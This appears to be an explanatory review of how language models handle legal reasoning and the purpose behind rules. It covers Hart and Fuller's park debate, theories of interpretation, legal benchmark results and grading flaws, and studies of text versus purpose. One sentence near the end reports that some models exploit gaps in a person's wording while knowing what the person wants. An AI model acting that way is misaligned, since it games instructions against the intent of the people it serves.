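# Legal reasoning in general-purpose language models, and how to teach them the policy behind rules

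## What legal reasoning involves and what the policy behind a rule is

Legal reasoning means working out what the law requires given a set of facts. General-purpose language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of it. They answer many legal questions as well as trained lawyers, but they fail most long legal tasks when every part has to be right. Whether they understand a rule's purpose in addition to its wording is a separate question. Legislators write rules to prevent some harm or secure some benefit. That purpose is the policy behind the rule, and it often determines the outcome of a case that the wording handles badly.

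### The models

A general-purpose language model is a kind of foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, an article on using law to guide AI, points out that nobody has to label this data, since the hidden text supplies the right answer, billions of times over. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, improvements increasingly come from work done after the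 initial training. Developers can use law at any of these stages, as raw text in pretraining, as worked examples in fine-tuning, or as the standard for scoring answers in reinforcement learning.

### The steps of legal reasoning

American legal scholars often divide legal reasoning into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, illustrates the steps with an invented company called BusinessMart. The company sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. A woman named Amy sues it in federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, so the court has to determine where the company is a citizen.

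Spotting the issue means seeing that the case raises the question of where BusinessMart has its "principal place of business". Recalling the rule means knowing that the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010) that this phrase refers to the place from which a corporation's high-level officers direct and control its activities. To apply the rule, a lawyer picks out the facts that matter under it. The chief executive and the board are high-level officers, and they work in California. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

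All of this depends on interpretation, the reading of unclear words. On its face, "principal place of business" could as easily mean the state with the most sales, which is Texas, or the state where the company makes things, which is Florida. The Supreme Court settled the meaning in *Hertz*. Without such a ruling, a lawyer would have to argue for a reading instead of recalling a settled one. Guha and colleagues list interpretation separately because it does not always fit neatly into the four steps, and they add a sixth skill, understanding how legal arguments work.

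Application and conclusion are easy to confuse. An answer that repeats the facts, quotes *Hertz* and names California is correct, but it contains no application because it never connects the board to the officers in the rule. Guha and colleagues therefore grade a model's explanation separately on whether it is free of errors (a misstated rule or fact, a wrong outcome, bad logic, bad arithmetic) and whether it contains the inferences that lead to the answer. They also include only questions with objectively correct answers, leaving out those on which reasonable people may differ. Many of the questions where purpose and policy matter are among those left out, so a high score on LegalBench is weak evidence of how well a model reasons about either.

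Courts often interpret an unclear word by its ordinary meaning, which is how a typical speaker of the language would understand it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes a 2024 American appeal that depended largely on the meaning of "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and it gave a sensible description of altering a yard or garden for aesthetic or practical purposes. When he asked about "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled, although typical speakers in some regions also use the word for a stocking cap.

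### Rules and standards

Legal commands are either rules or standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a rule as a command with a determinate result that follows from one or more triggering facts. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, so a driver doing 66 has broken it even if the road was empty. A standard, such as "drive reasonably," requires judgment because what counts as reasonable depends on the weather and the traffic.

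The choice between rules and standards depends partly on cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, because everyone deciding how to act and every judge reviewing the act later has to work out what the standard requires. This is because a rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets it afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out what it requires at little cost.

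A rule will cover some cases it should not and miss some that it should cover. Nay gives the example of a driver who obeys the speed limit and so reaches the hospital too late to save a passenger's life. A standard would have let that driver go faster. Most legal provisions fall somewhere between rules and standards. Nay quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg on drunk-driving laws, which in many American states require a finding of intoxication above a fixed blood alcohol level and leave lower levels to judgment.

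Legal reasoning matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, because instructions to AI systems leave gaps, as laws and contracts do. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that will happen in their dealings, and legislators cannot foresee every situation in which a court will apply their statute. Nay argues that nobody can list in advance the right action for every situation an AI system will meet after training, either. For example, someone who tells an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight may not think to rule out a 30-hour layover. Contract law fills such gaps with standards like "reasonable" and with unwritten background expectations. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who drew the comparison with incomplete contracts in 2019, concluded that AI systems will need to do something similar and count it against an action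 if the surrounding community treats it as wrongful. Nay goes further and proposes using law itself as material for alignment. Legal experience is relevant even without that proposal, because an assistant can fail either by following the words of an instruction to an absurd result or by overriding clear words on a bad guess about what the user wanted.

### Text and purpose: no vehicles in the park

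The text of a rule, or its letter, is what its words cover. Its purpose, or spirit, is the aim it was meant to serve. The standard example of how the two can differ is a one-line rule against vehicles in a park, which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller debated in back-to-back articles.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" for people to communicate rules with it, and that around this core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic cannot settle these cases, because a judge can deduce that the rule bars roller skates only after deciding that they are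 vehicles, and the facts do not determine that decision. Hart accepts that some idea of what the law ought to be seems to make one such decision better than another, but he does not accept that it must therefore be a moral judgment.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denies that even the core works this way. Fuller says the car is an easy case because everyone can see roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the city wants quiet or wants to protect people out for a stroll, so nobody needs to ask which. Fuller then supposes that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and asks whether it falls in the core or the penumbra.

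The truck is a good objection because it is as clearly a vehicle as any car, yet hardly anyone would call the case easy. But it does not show that the wording is irrelevant. If the rule is meant to keep the park quiet, there is just as much reason to exclude a brass band, yet no one reads "no vehicles" as a ban on trumpets. Purpose can narrow what the words cover and help to choose among the things they might cover, but it is much harder to use it to add things they plainly leave out.

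Fuller's other example is harder to fit within that limit. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, dozes off sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. The passenger has broken the letter of the statute but not its evident purpose, which was to stop people taking over the benches. The man with the blanket has done the reverse. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the man with the blanket and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law, and plainly thinks not. A stricter reader would free the man with the blanket too, because he had not slept. Experimenters now build short invented cases on the same pattern. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), for example, a rule bans shoes to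 keep a floor clean, and a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks only the letter of it.

Understanding a rule's purpose takes knowledge of the world. Fuller gives the example of an unfinished sentence: "All improvements must be promptly reported to". If it ends with the head nurse, the improvements are in patients, and a reader starts to wonder whether the hospital is short of beds. If it ends with the town planning authority, the improvements are buildings. Readers work this out by asking what evil the rule is meant to avert and what good it is meant to promote. They can answer only because they know something about hospitals and towns beyond the dictionary definitions of the words.

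### Theories of interpretation

Modern American judges disagree in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide for members of the US Congress, describes two main theories. Textualism gives priority to a law's words, and purposivism gives priority to its purpose. Supporters of both say they are carrying out the legislature's will, but they accept that what it actually intended about a particular case is usually unknowable. Purposivists therefore ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the statute, while textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey with its words.

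Textualists argue that legislators vote on a text, and that an awkward clause in it may have been needed to reach a compromise, which a judge undoes by tidying the clause up to fit the statute's purpose. They also suspect that judges who look for unexpressed purposes tend to find their own. Purposivists answer that legislators pass laws to solve problems, and that a court serves the legislature badly if it ignores the problem and the committee reports explaining it. Their critics reply that a large assembly has no single intention and that its records often contradict one another. *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that some scholars dispute the claim that textualism's principles are neutral.

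In practice, textualist and purposivist judges both look at ordinary meaning and the rest of the statute, and differ more over the order and weight they give each kind of evidence. A purposivist can easily conclude that the rule doesn't cover Fuller's memorial truck. A textualist needs more argument but can reach the same conclusion, since ordinary meaning depends on context and a person who says "no vehicles in the park" may well not be talking about monuments.

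Formalism is harder to define. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the nineteenth century it meant the belief that judges could deduce the correct outcome of a case from principles in earlier cases. Critics used the word as an insult. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, illustrates their complaint with the rule banning vehicles from a park. A judge notices that every past case involved something with four wheels that carries a person on land, and so admits helicopters and bans wheelchairs. Hart thought "formalism" was the wrong name for this fault, because logic does not tell a judge how to read "vehicle", and this judge has chosen a stupid reading.

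In the sense that matters for language models, formalism means deciding by the stated law alone, without regard to sympathy for a party or the fairness of the result. It differs from textualism, which is a view about what the law means rather than about whether anything besides the law may affect the decision. A judge could read every statute for its purpose and still be a formalist, as long as the judge didn't let a defendant's likeability affect the ruling.

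### Policy, and four levels of understanding it

The purpose of a particular rule is narrower than policy, which covers the harms, benefits and competing interests at stake across a whole body of law. For example, the purpose of banning vehicles from a park may be to keep it quiet, but the policy of park law also includes safety, access for people who cannot walk far, emergency care and the cost of upkeep, and these concerns can conflict. The closest equivalent in the Congressional Research Service's account is the "policy context" that purposivists consult, meaning evidence of how a reasonable person who knew the circumstances behind a law would try to solve the problem it addressed.

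Policy understanding is the ability to state, apply, infer and weigh the purposes and policies behind rules, including in cases nobody foresaw. These four abilities form a working scale, and each level below has a test question about the park.

1. Reciting a rule's purpose. "The ordinance says that it exists to keep the park quiet. Why does the city ban vehicles?" Reading is enough here, and for a famous statute memory is enough, so a right answer shows little.
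2. Using a stated purpose to decide a case. "The city banned vehicles to keep the park quiet. Does the ban's purpose give any reason to keep out a gardener's silent electric cart?" A good check is to ask again with the purpose changed to the safety of small children and everything else the same. The answer should change too.
3. Inferring an unstated purpose. "An ordinance bans vehicles from the park between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., exempts bicycles and gives no reasons. What is it probably for, and would that purpose cover an electric scooter?" The hours and the exemption suggest the neighbours' sleep, which a near-silent scooter does not disturb. Nothing in the wording says so, and as with Fuller's nurse the reader has to bring some knowledge of how people live.
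4. Weighing policies that conflict. "The city wants to run a small bus through the park for visitors who cannot walk far. The ban protects quiet and safety. Should it give way, on what conditions, and who should decide?"

The bus question has no answer key, but a grader can still check whether an answer identifies the interests on each side, explains what each side stands to lose and looks for an arrangement that does less harm to them, such as a walking-pace speed limit or fixed hours. It is easy to overlook that lawmakers have sometimes already struck the balance, in which case the right answer is to leave it alone. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2019 case, *Sturgeon v. Frost*, in which the Supreme Court treated a federal law as a settlement between two potentially conflicting goals and rejected a reading that would have undermined it. If the park ordinance already lists the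 vehicles it allows, and the council considered buses and left them off, a model that concludes the bus should be admitted gets the law wrong, however well it weighs the policies.

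## How accurately general models answer legal questions

The best general-purpose models now answer nearly nine in ten short legal questions correctly, and law professors usually prefer their answers to those of other professors. On whole pieces of legal work, such as a report on the contracts of a company for sale, the best models get everything right about a quarter of the time. These results are compatible because the tests use different definitions of success.

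### Short questions

By 13 October 2026, the testing company Vals AI had run about 150 models on LegalBench, a set of 162 tasks that Guha and colleagues collected. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). Progress on LegalBench has slowed. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.46%, but a 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 84.32%.

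Some of the remaining errors are arguable. One question is "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model named Rule 5, which covers papers the parties later serve on each other, and mentioned Rule 4 only at the end. Vals AI marked this answer wrong. But the question doesn't specify which notice it concerns, and a lawyer would probably ask a client which one they meant.

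LEXam, a collection of 7,537 questions from 340 law exams, combines multiple-choice questions with open ones that need a written argument. In Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), models read long Canadian court decisions to find the best precedent, pull out an exact passage, put events in order or calculate an amount. Its second version has about 400 questions. Grok 4.3 led in May 2026 with 79.31%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 73.42%. The older GPT 4.1 came third with 69.88%, ahead of the newer GPT 5.5 with 66.24%, so generally better models did not reliably score higher. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated, meaning it no longer shows much progress, although the best model still got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

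### Law professors compare answers

Tests with an answer key leave out much of what lawyers do, because two opposed answers to a hard legal question can both be good. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, avoided this problem by asking professors which of two answers they would rather give to a student. Sixteen contract law professors from fourteen American law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 questions, split evenly among what a case or statute says, what a doctrine means, how the law applies to invented facts, and the policy behind a rule. Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written.

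Two Google systems answered all 40 questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no outside material, and NotebookLM, which could look things up in the casebook. The researchers instructed both to act like law professors and to match the length of the professors' own answers, ideally about 90 words. In August 2025 the professors compared unsigned answers, two at a time, and had to pick one from each pair. They never judged their own work.

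*AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Stanford Law School's announcement of the results, reports that the judges picked the model's answer over the professor's about 75% of the time. The study included 2,918 comparisons in total, but some were between the two models, Gemini and NotebookLM, and the 75% doesn't apply to those. All sixteen judges preferred the models overall, though one did so only 56% of the time. The best professor won about half of their contests with the models, and the weakest won 3%. NotebookLM had access to the casebook but lost about 60% of its contests with Gemini.

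Judges could also flag an answer as "Low Quality: Harms student learning", meaning that it was likely to mislead a student or get in the way of learning. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors', with rates for individual professors ranging from 1% to nearly 40%. The study didn't measure whether an answer would have lost a client's case.

The professors were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to look nothing up. They might have done better with more time and access to sources. Longer answers tended to win, so the judges may have been rewarding style. Salinas and colleagues tested this by predicting each result from length, structure, readability and similar features, and the models won more often than those features predicted. Style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage. However, no one checked the answers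 against the law, and a judge choosing quickly between two short paragraphs could have missed a fluently written mistake on a small point of doctrine.

The two systems are now old. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used the model Llama-4 Maverick as the judge, after finding that it matched the professors' majority view about as well as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every model above the average professor.

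### Whole pieces of legal work

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark around longer assignments. In *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain that each task gives the model an instruction and a client's file, and requires it to produce a document for review. The model works as an agent, opening files, running commands and editing documents by itself. In one published example, the file holds the contracts of a company that someone wants to buy. The model must find the clauses that restrict a change of owner or a transfer of the contract, and report on them to the deal team.

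A grader then checks the document against a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), from a second testing company, Artificial Analysis, presents the all-pass rate as the main score, meaning the share of tasks in which the document meets every criterion. Both testing companies use the 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, which cover 24 areas of practice.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, ranks Gemini 4 Argon first with an all-pass rate of 27.08%, though the model met 96.30% of the individual criteria. With only 120 tasks, the standard error on a score like this is about four percentage points, so the top five models, which scored between 23% and 27%, are too close to rank.

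Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is stricter. It checks for hallucinations, which are statements that the source documents don't support, and gives a document no credit if one of them would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI model with a built-in legal search index, has the highest score at 20.8%. The best general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 15.0%, although it met 93.8% of the criteria.

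| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI | All-pass rate with hallucination check, Artificial Analysis | Misleading hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely misstates its sources and scores about the same in both runs, while Meta's Muse Wonder loses more than half its score in the stricter run. The check can't explain every difference, because the two companies also use different grading models, and Claude Fable 5.2 does slightly better in the stricter run. But a list of criteria alone is clearly a poor way to detect invented claims. Another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model near the top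 of Artificial Analysis' table, but it averaged 1.68 misleading hallucinations per task and had an all-pass rate of 8.9%.

### How 95% of the criteria becomes 21% of the tasks

If a model meets each of a task's *n* criteria independently with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With 30 criteria and a 95% chance on each, this is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The model misses an average of 1.5 criteria per task, which is enough to fail most tasks. It would miss at most one criterion in 55% of tasks and at most two in 81%. To meet every criterion in 90% of tasks, it would need a 99.65% chance on each.

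By the same arithmetic, a model that gets 88.56% of LegalBench's short questions right would get 30 unrelated ones right in a row less than 3% of the time. In that sense, the high and low scores reflect similar reliability, and the longer tasks are harder to pass mainly because they contain more chances to make a mistake.

All this assumes that the criteria are independent, and in real work they aren't. A model that mixes up the buyer and the seller will fail a dozen criteria at once. If a model meets 95% of the criteria on 100 tasks with 30 criteria each, it misses 150. Those misses could all fall in five tasks, in which case the other 95 pass, or every task could have at least one, in which case none pass. One therefore can't infer much about the all-pass rate from the share of criteria met without knowing how the mistakes cluster. Vals AI lists the two rates side by side for eight models,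 and the figures match what roughly 30 to 37 independent criteria per task would produce. This doesn't prove independence, because longer lists with clustered mistakes would produce the same figures.

Whether the all-pass rate is too harsh depends on which criterion the model missed. A supervising lawyer can add a missing date in a minute, but if the report omits a clause that lets the company's largest customer leave after the sale, the buyer may pay far too much. Both omissions count equally in the all-pass rate. They also count equally in the average over criteria, where both look minor. Artificial Analysis also calculates how many documents miss at most one or two criteria, which is a closer measure of how much checking a lawyer would still have to do.

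### Longer chains of steps and distracting facts

Harvey's tasks show that models make mistakes, but the causes aren't easy to see. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that lets researchers change one source of difficulty at a time. It uses the American law on what people may keep when they go bankrupt. Statutes exempt certain kinds of property from seizure, usually up to a limit, such as $4,450 for a motor vehicle under a federal provision. Each state has its own list, and some states don't let people use the federal one.

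Legal experts put these statutes into a structured form that a program can read, including each exemption's limit, whether a married couple gets double, and whether claiming it rules out another. They also labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that cover them. The program generates a case by sampling a debtor, a set of dates and homes, and some possessions, then writes out the facts using sentence templates that a legal professional has checked. It then searches the legally valid ways of assigning exemptions for the one that protects the most property. The program can produce unlimited new questions without anyone writing an answer key, and the published set has 9,765.

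A full question has five steps. The model has to work out which exemption laws the debtor may use, which exemptions cover each possession, how much each exemption could protect, how much property would be left for the creditors, and what the best complete schedule of claims is. In one question that covers only the first step, the model has to work out which exemption laws Luis Gonzalez may use. He moved to Pennsylvania on 21 March 2020 and to Arizona on 29 February 2024, then filed for bankruptcy on 14 July 2024.

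1. Count back 730 days from the filing, to 15 July 2022. If Gonzalez had lived in a single state since then, that state's law would apply, but Gonzalez has lived in two.
2. In that case the Bankruptcy Code looks at the 180 days before the 730-day period and picks the state where the debtor lived for most of them. Gonzalez was in Pennsylvania throughout.
3. Check whether Pennsylvania forbids the federal exemptions. It doesn't, so the answer is "Federal, Pennsylvania".

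Anyone who went by the current address would have wrongly answered Arizona. The 13 models that Servantez and colleagues tested scored lower when there were more homes, because they had more dates to compare. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model leaves out a right answer or adds a wrong one. GPT-5 scored 1.00 with one home, 0.93 with two, 0.85 with three, 0.69 with four and 0.67 with five. Choosing the wrong jurisdiction also causes errors in later steps, because the model then uses the wrong statutes. In another set of cases, GPT-5 scored 0.71 at matching possessions to exemptions, but 0.98 when the prompt included the right jurisdictions. Much of its apparent trouble with matching therefore came from errors in choosing the jurisdiction.

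Distracting statements lower accuracy mostly in the later steps of a task. In one case, Megha and Dalia Joshi live in Wisconsin, but Megha spends 28 days in Arizona on a boating course, and the debtor's name is on a savings account that belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. Neither fact matters, because a short course doesn't change where someone lives and the money isn't theirs. The strongest models mostly ignored irrelevant facts when they only had to match possessions to exemptions. GPT-5 scored 0.82 without them and 0.84 with them. When models had to produce the complete schedule, the same kind of facts cut GPT-5's score from 0.84 to 0.53 and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 0.88 to 0.15.

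Servantez and colleagues conclude that the harm from distractions compounds as the reasoning gets longer. The scoring probably contributes too, because it is all-pass within each question. A schedule counts as correct only if every claim in it is legal and it protects as much as the best schedule, so a single claim for the nephew's savings can make it incorrect, while the matching score is an average over the possessions. Adding possessions alone did little harm to the strongest models. GPT-5's full-schedule score fell from 0.95 with two possessions to 0.91 with eight.

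Oddly, giving a model intermediate answers that were supposed to be correct sometimes lowered its score. When GPT-5 had to calculate how much property the creditors could take, it scored 0.65 unaided and 0.56 when the prompt told it how much each exemption could protect. Servantez and colleagues suspected that training had taught such models to reason from beginning to end, so starting in the middle hurt their performance. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026), an audit of nine tests, found that some of the supplied amounts conflicted with the final answers, which may be a simpler explanation. For a married couple's $8,200 car, the supplied step gave $4,450 as the most that the vehicle exemption could protect, but the final answer protected the whole car under that exemption because each spouse could claim it.

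Xiao and Cai then ran amended versions of 69 of the cases, using only federal exemptions and stating who owned what. With the original amounts in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 50 cases. With corrected amounts it solved 68, and with no amounts it solved all 69, as did GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. The conflict can't fully explain the odd result, because GPT-5 also did worse when the prompt only listed the applicable exemptions, without amounts. Still, the three newer models are small and cheap, and they solved a problem that much larger models struggled with a year earlier. The amended cases leave out the distractions and the step about homes, so they don't show whether newer models can handle those. But the results suggest that the published scores, which come from 2025 models, are a poor guide to what current models can do.

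### Errors in the tests and the graders

LegalBench, like OpenExempt, has faults. One of its tasks has models calculate how much tax someone owes, and the published scoring program deletes the decimal point before reading the answer. An answer of $259,487.13 turns into nearly $26 million and fails, although the right figure is $259,487. When Xiao and Cai repaired the program and rescored the same answers from three models, the number that passed rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the order of the models changed. The task is one of 162, so if the tasks count equally, repairing it would add about half a point to a model's overall score. Xiao and Cai found no errors in the answer key for LegalBench's questions of the BusinessMart kind.

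Faulty criteria distort scores more under all-pass scoring, because a model that misses one criterion fails the whole task. For the current version of its benchmark, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to satisfy. Before their removal, these may have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible for any model to pass.

Contamination, by contrast, inflates scores. A test's questions and answers may have been in a model's pretraining data, in which case a right answer may show only recall. LegalBench has been public since 2023, and the score table doesn't separate recall from reasoning. The other tests are better protected. Vals AI drew its Canadian cases from decisions issued after the models' training data ended, Harvey keeps its 120 tasks private, and OpenExempt's program can generate new cases at any time. The Stanford professors wrote their questions for the study, so memorised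 answers can't explain the result, though the models' training data almost certainly included plenty about the leading contract cases.

Most tests of open answers depend on models as graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)* describes a trial on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which GPT-4o gave models' papers much higher marks than the human examiners did. Its marks were especially inflated for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, which are easy to imitate. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might do better. Favouritism is also a risk, as GPT 5.1 grades the CaseLaw answers and came second on that test. This seems to matter less on Harvey's tasks. Vals AI uses graders from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company's models are near the top of its table. Artificial Analysis averages three graders from different companies and found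 minimal self-preference.

Grading answers against a list of criteria, or rubric, may itself be less reliable than comparing them in pairs. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, describes an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which practising lawyers assessed answers to 30 tasks. The answers were written at three levels of quality. The lawyers recovered these levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely when they scored the same answers with a rubric. A GPT-5.4 grader also agreed better with the lawyers when it compared answers in pairs. This supports the Stanford study's method, but it doesn't discredit rubrics. The experimenters hadn't checked their rubric against graded answers, and their three levels differed in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are good at detecting.

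### Questions from people without lawyers

Even a well-designed test can overstate how well a model would serve the public. People who know the law wrote or edited most of these questions, so the questions include only the relevant facts and use the right terms. A tenant facing eviction doesn't know which facts are relevant, and may write at length about the landlord's rudeness, forget the date on the notice, and assume that a rule a neighbour mentioned is correct. Scores on expert-prepared questions are therefore closer to an upper bound on the accuracy people without lawyers would get, and claims that AI widens access to justice need evidence from messier questions like the tenant's.

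This objection is worth taking seriously because language models generally do worse with long, error-ridden or incomplete input. OpenExempt's irrelevant facts substantially lowered performance even though the rest of each question was clean. However, a chatbot can ask what the notice says and when it arrived, while most tests allow only a single reply. Models also did about as well on the Stanford questions in which a student had misunderstood the law as on the rest, though a professor wrote those misunderstandings and probably made them neater than real ones.

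Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLAWBENCH*, tried to test the messier situation directly, for Chinese law. They adapted 850 questions from real cases and wrote about 12,500 grading criteria. In the consultation tasks, they kept or added vagueness, emotion and missing facts. For example, someone may claim to be the victim of fraud when the offence is illegal fundraising. The model has to ask about the missing facts that would decide the matter, and each criterion in these tasks corresponds to one such fact. Other tasks involve analysing a dispute or drafting a legal document. None of the ten models tested did well.

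A model can reach the right conclusion through weak reasoning. In one example, a couple divorced on paper, went on living together, and fell out over lottery winnings. A model correctly concluded that each owned half. Its answer received 76.5 points out of 80 from a grader without detailed criteria, but only 49 from a grader with them, including full marks for the conclusion. The answer left out the reason for the divorce, which was to qualify to buy one home while keeping another at a public rent. It also relied only on fraud where it should have considered a serious misunderstanding, and it omitted a provision on dividing jointly owned property.

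PLawBench doesn't measure how much messy questions reduce a model's accuracy, because it has no clean versions of the same questions. Giving a model each problem twice, once in a lawyer's words and once in a client's, would measure the difference.

### How much policy the tests cover

A model can score high on LegalBench or CaseLaw without any of the four levels of policy understanding. It can place BusinessMart in California without knowing why federal courts hear such disputes. OpenExempt is the clearest case. Servantez and colleagues wanted answers beyond dispute, so they left out provisions that depend on subjective standards, such as whether a possession is "reasonably necessary". The program that computes the answers gets every question right by the benchmark's own standard, but it contains no information about why the law lets a bankrupt person keep a hearing aid.

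Purpose may matter on the longer tests, but their scores don't measure it separately. A good report on a company's contracts takes account of why the buyer wants to know about them, and a law exam may well ask for the reasons behind a rule. The all-pass rate and the overall LEXam score both combine such points with everything else. PLawBench groups its criteria under six headings, from identifying the issue to professional ethics, and purpose isn't one of them. So none of these three scores can establish that a model has reached even the first level.

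The Stanford study provides more evidence because it includes ten policy questions. Gemini beat the professors on these about as often as on the others, with a win rate between 74%, its lowest (for invented facts), and 77%, its highest (for recalling cases and statutes). The judges also agreed most on the policy questions, so the result probably doesn't reflect personal taste. It is good evidence for the first level, explaining what a rule is for, but weaker evidence for the fourth, weighing policies that conflict, although Salinas and colleagues say that such questions call for it. A 90-word answer has room to name the considerations on each side but hardly any to weigh them, and the model may have been trained on casebooks full of arguments about contract policy.

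Testing the second and third levels requires questions like the ones about the park, in which a rule's purpose changes or goes unstated. The Stanford professors' questions weren't designed to test those levels.

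## Whether models apply a rule by its text or its purpose

Language models consider both a rule's text and its purpose. In short invented cases that state the purpose, models are more likely to say that someone broke the rule if they violated its text, and also if they defeated its purpose. The text usually has more influence, as it does on people's judgments. It is less clear how well models do when they aren't told the purpose. Some models exploit a gap in a person's wording even when they can correctly report what that person wants.

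### Four customers and a ban on dogs

In the most direct test, *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave people and models the same set of these cases, known as vignettes. In one, a restaurant owner puts up a sign reading "No Dogs Permitted" to prevent interruptions by unruly pets, and each of four versions has a different customer. Nunes and colleagues also wrote new vignettes to match the published ones, with a slightly different sign and different customers.

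| Published vignette | New vignette | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Bill brings a naughty pet monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend | No | No |

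After each version, the reader rates the statement that the customer broke the rule from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Joe and Steve are easy cases because the rule's text and purpose give the same answer. Text and purpose conflict for Derek and Bill, so those cases show which one a reader relies on. A reader who went only by the text would say that Derek broke the rule and Bill didn't, while one who went only by the purpose would say the opposite.

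Most readers do something in between, so Nunes and colleagues estimated how much each factor matters. Suppose a reader gives Joe a 7, Derek a 5, Bill a 3 and Steve a 1. The two customers who broke the text average 6 and the other two average 2, so breaking the text adds four points. The two who defeated the purpose average 5 and the other two average 3, so defeating the purpose adds two points. This reader gives the text twice as much weight as the purpose.

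### How people judge the same rules

The ban on dogs comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested a version of it on 272 volunteers to find out whether people think about rules more as Hart did or as Fuller did. Of the volunteers, 96% said that a misbehaved dog broke the rule, 48% said that the owner of a guide dog did, and 7% said that a goldfish did. Across the whole study, both text and purpose affected the verdicts, and text had the stronger effect.

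*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports experiments with 5,794 participants, including a survey in 15 countries that found a general tendency to put a rule's letter above its spirit, though the strength of this tendency varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were readier to disregard their moral view of what someone had done. In a two-player game, people also read rules more literally when they had to reach the same verdict without talking to each other, since the literal meaning is an obvious point to agree on when moral views differ. A model that matches the general public may therefore be less literal than a lawyer would be.

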